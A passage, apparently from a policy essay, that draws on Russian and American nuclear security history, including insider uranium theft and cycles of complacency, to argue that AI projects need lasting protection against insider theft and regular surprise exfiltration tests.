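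Help can also end abruptly. Russia let its main agreement with the United States lapse in 2013 and refused further help securing uranium and plutonium in late 2014. By then it could pay for much of the work itself and didn't want American contractors at sensitive sites. Foreign helpers should therefore train local replacements from the start. Tobey (2012), in *Comments on the Russia Case*, adds that governments dislike planning for hypothetical crises but have to prepare in advance because time is short once a crisis begins.

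### After the emergency

The risk of insider theft continues after the lawful government regains control. In 1992, an employee at a Russian nuclear plant in Podolsk stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over five months. Police caught the thief by chance during an unrelated investigation. An employee at an AI company could also copy valuable code or data a little at a time, after the soldiers and investigators have left.

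Bunn describes American nuclear security as long periods of complacency interrupted by shocks. In 1985 a special review made 94 recommendations, and the Energy Department then spent about $1.5 billion on improvements. Within a few years its security budgets were falling again, and its managers warned that they could not protect weapons and materials adequately without immediate action. Bunn also found that operators were equally satisfied with their security whether it was strong or weak, so an AI project shouldn't rely on its staff's confidence to judge whether it is secure.

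Bunn found that failed tests and critical investigations had sometimes been enough to bring about important changes without a disaster. Twice a year, an AI project could have outsiders try to copy a dummy file, without warning the security team, and report the result to the overseers. These tests will matter most several years after the crisis, when many of the people who lived through it have left.
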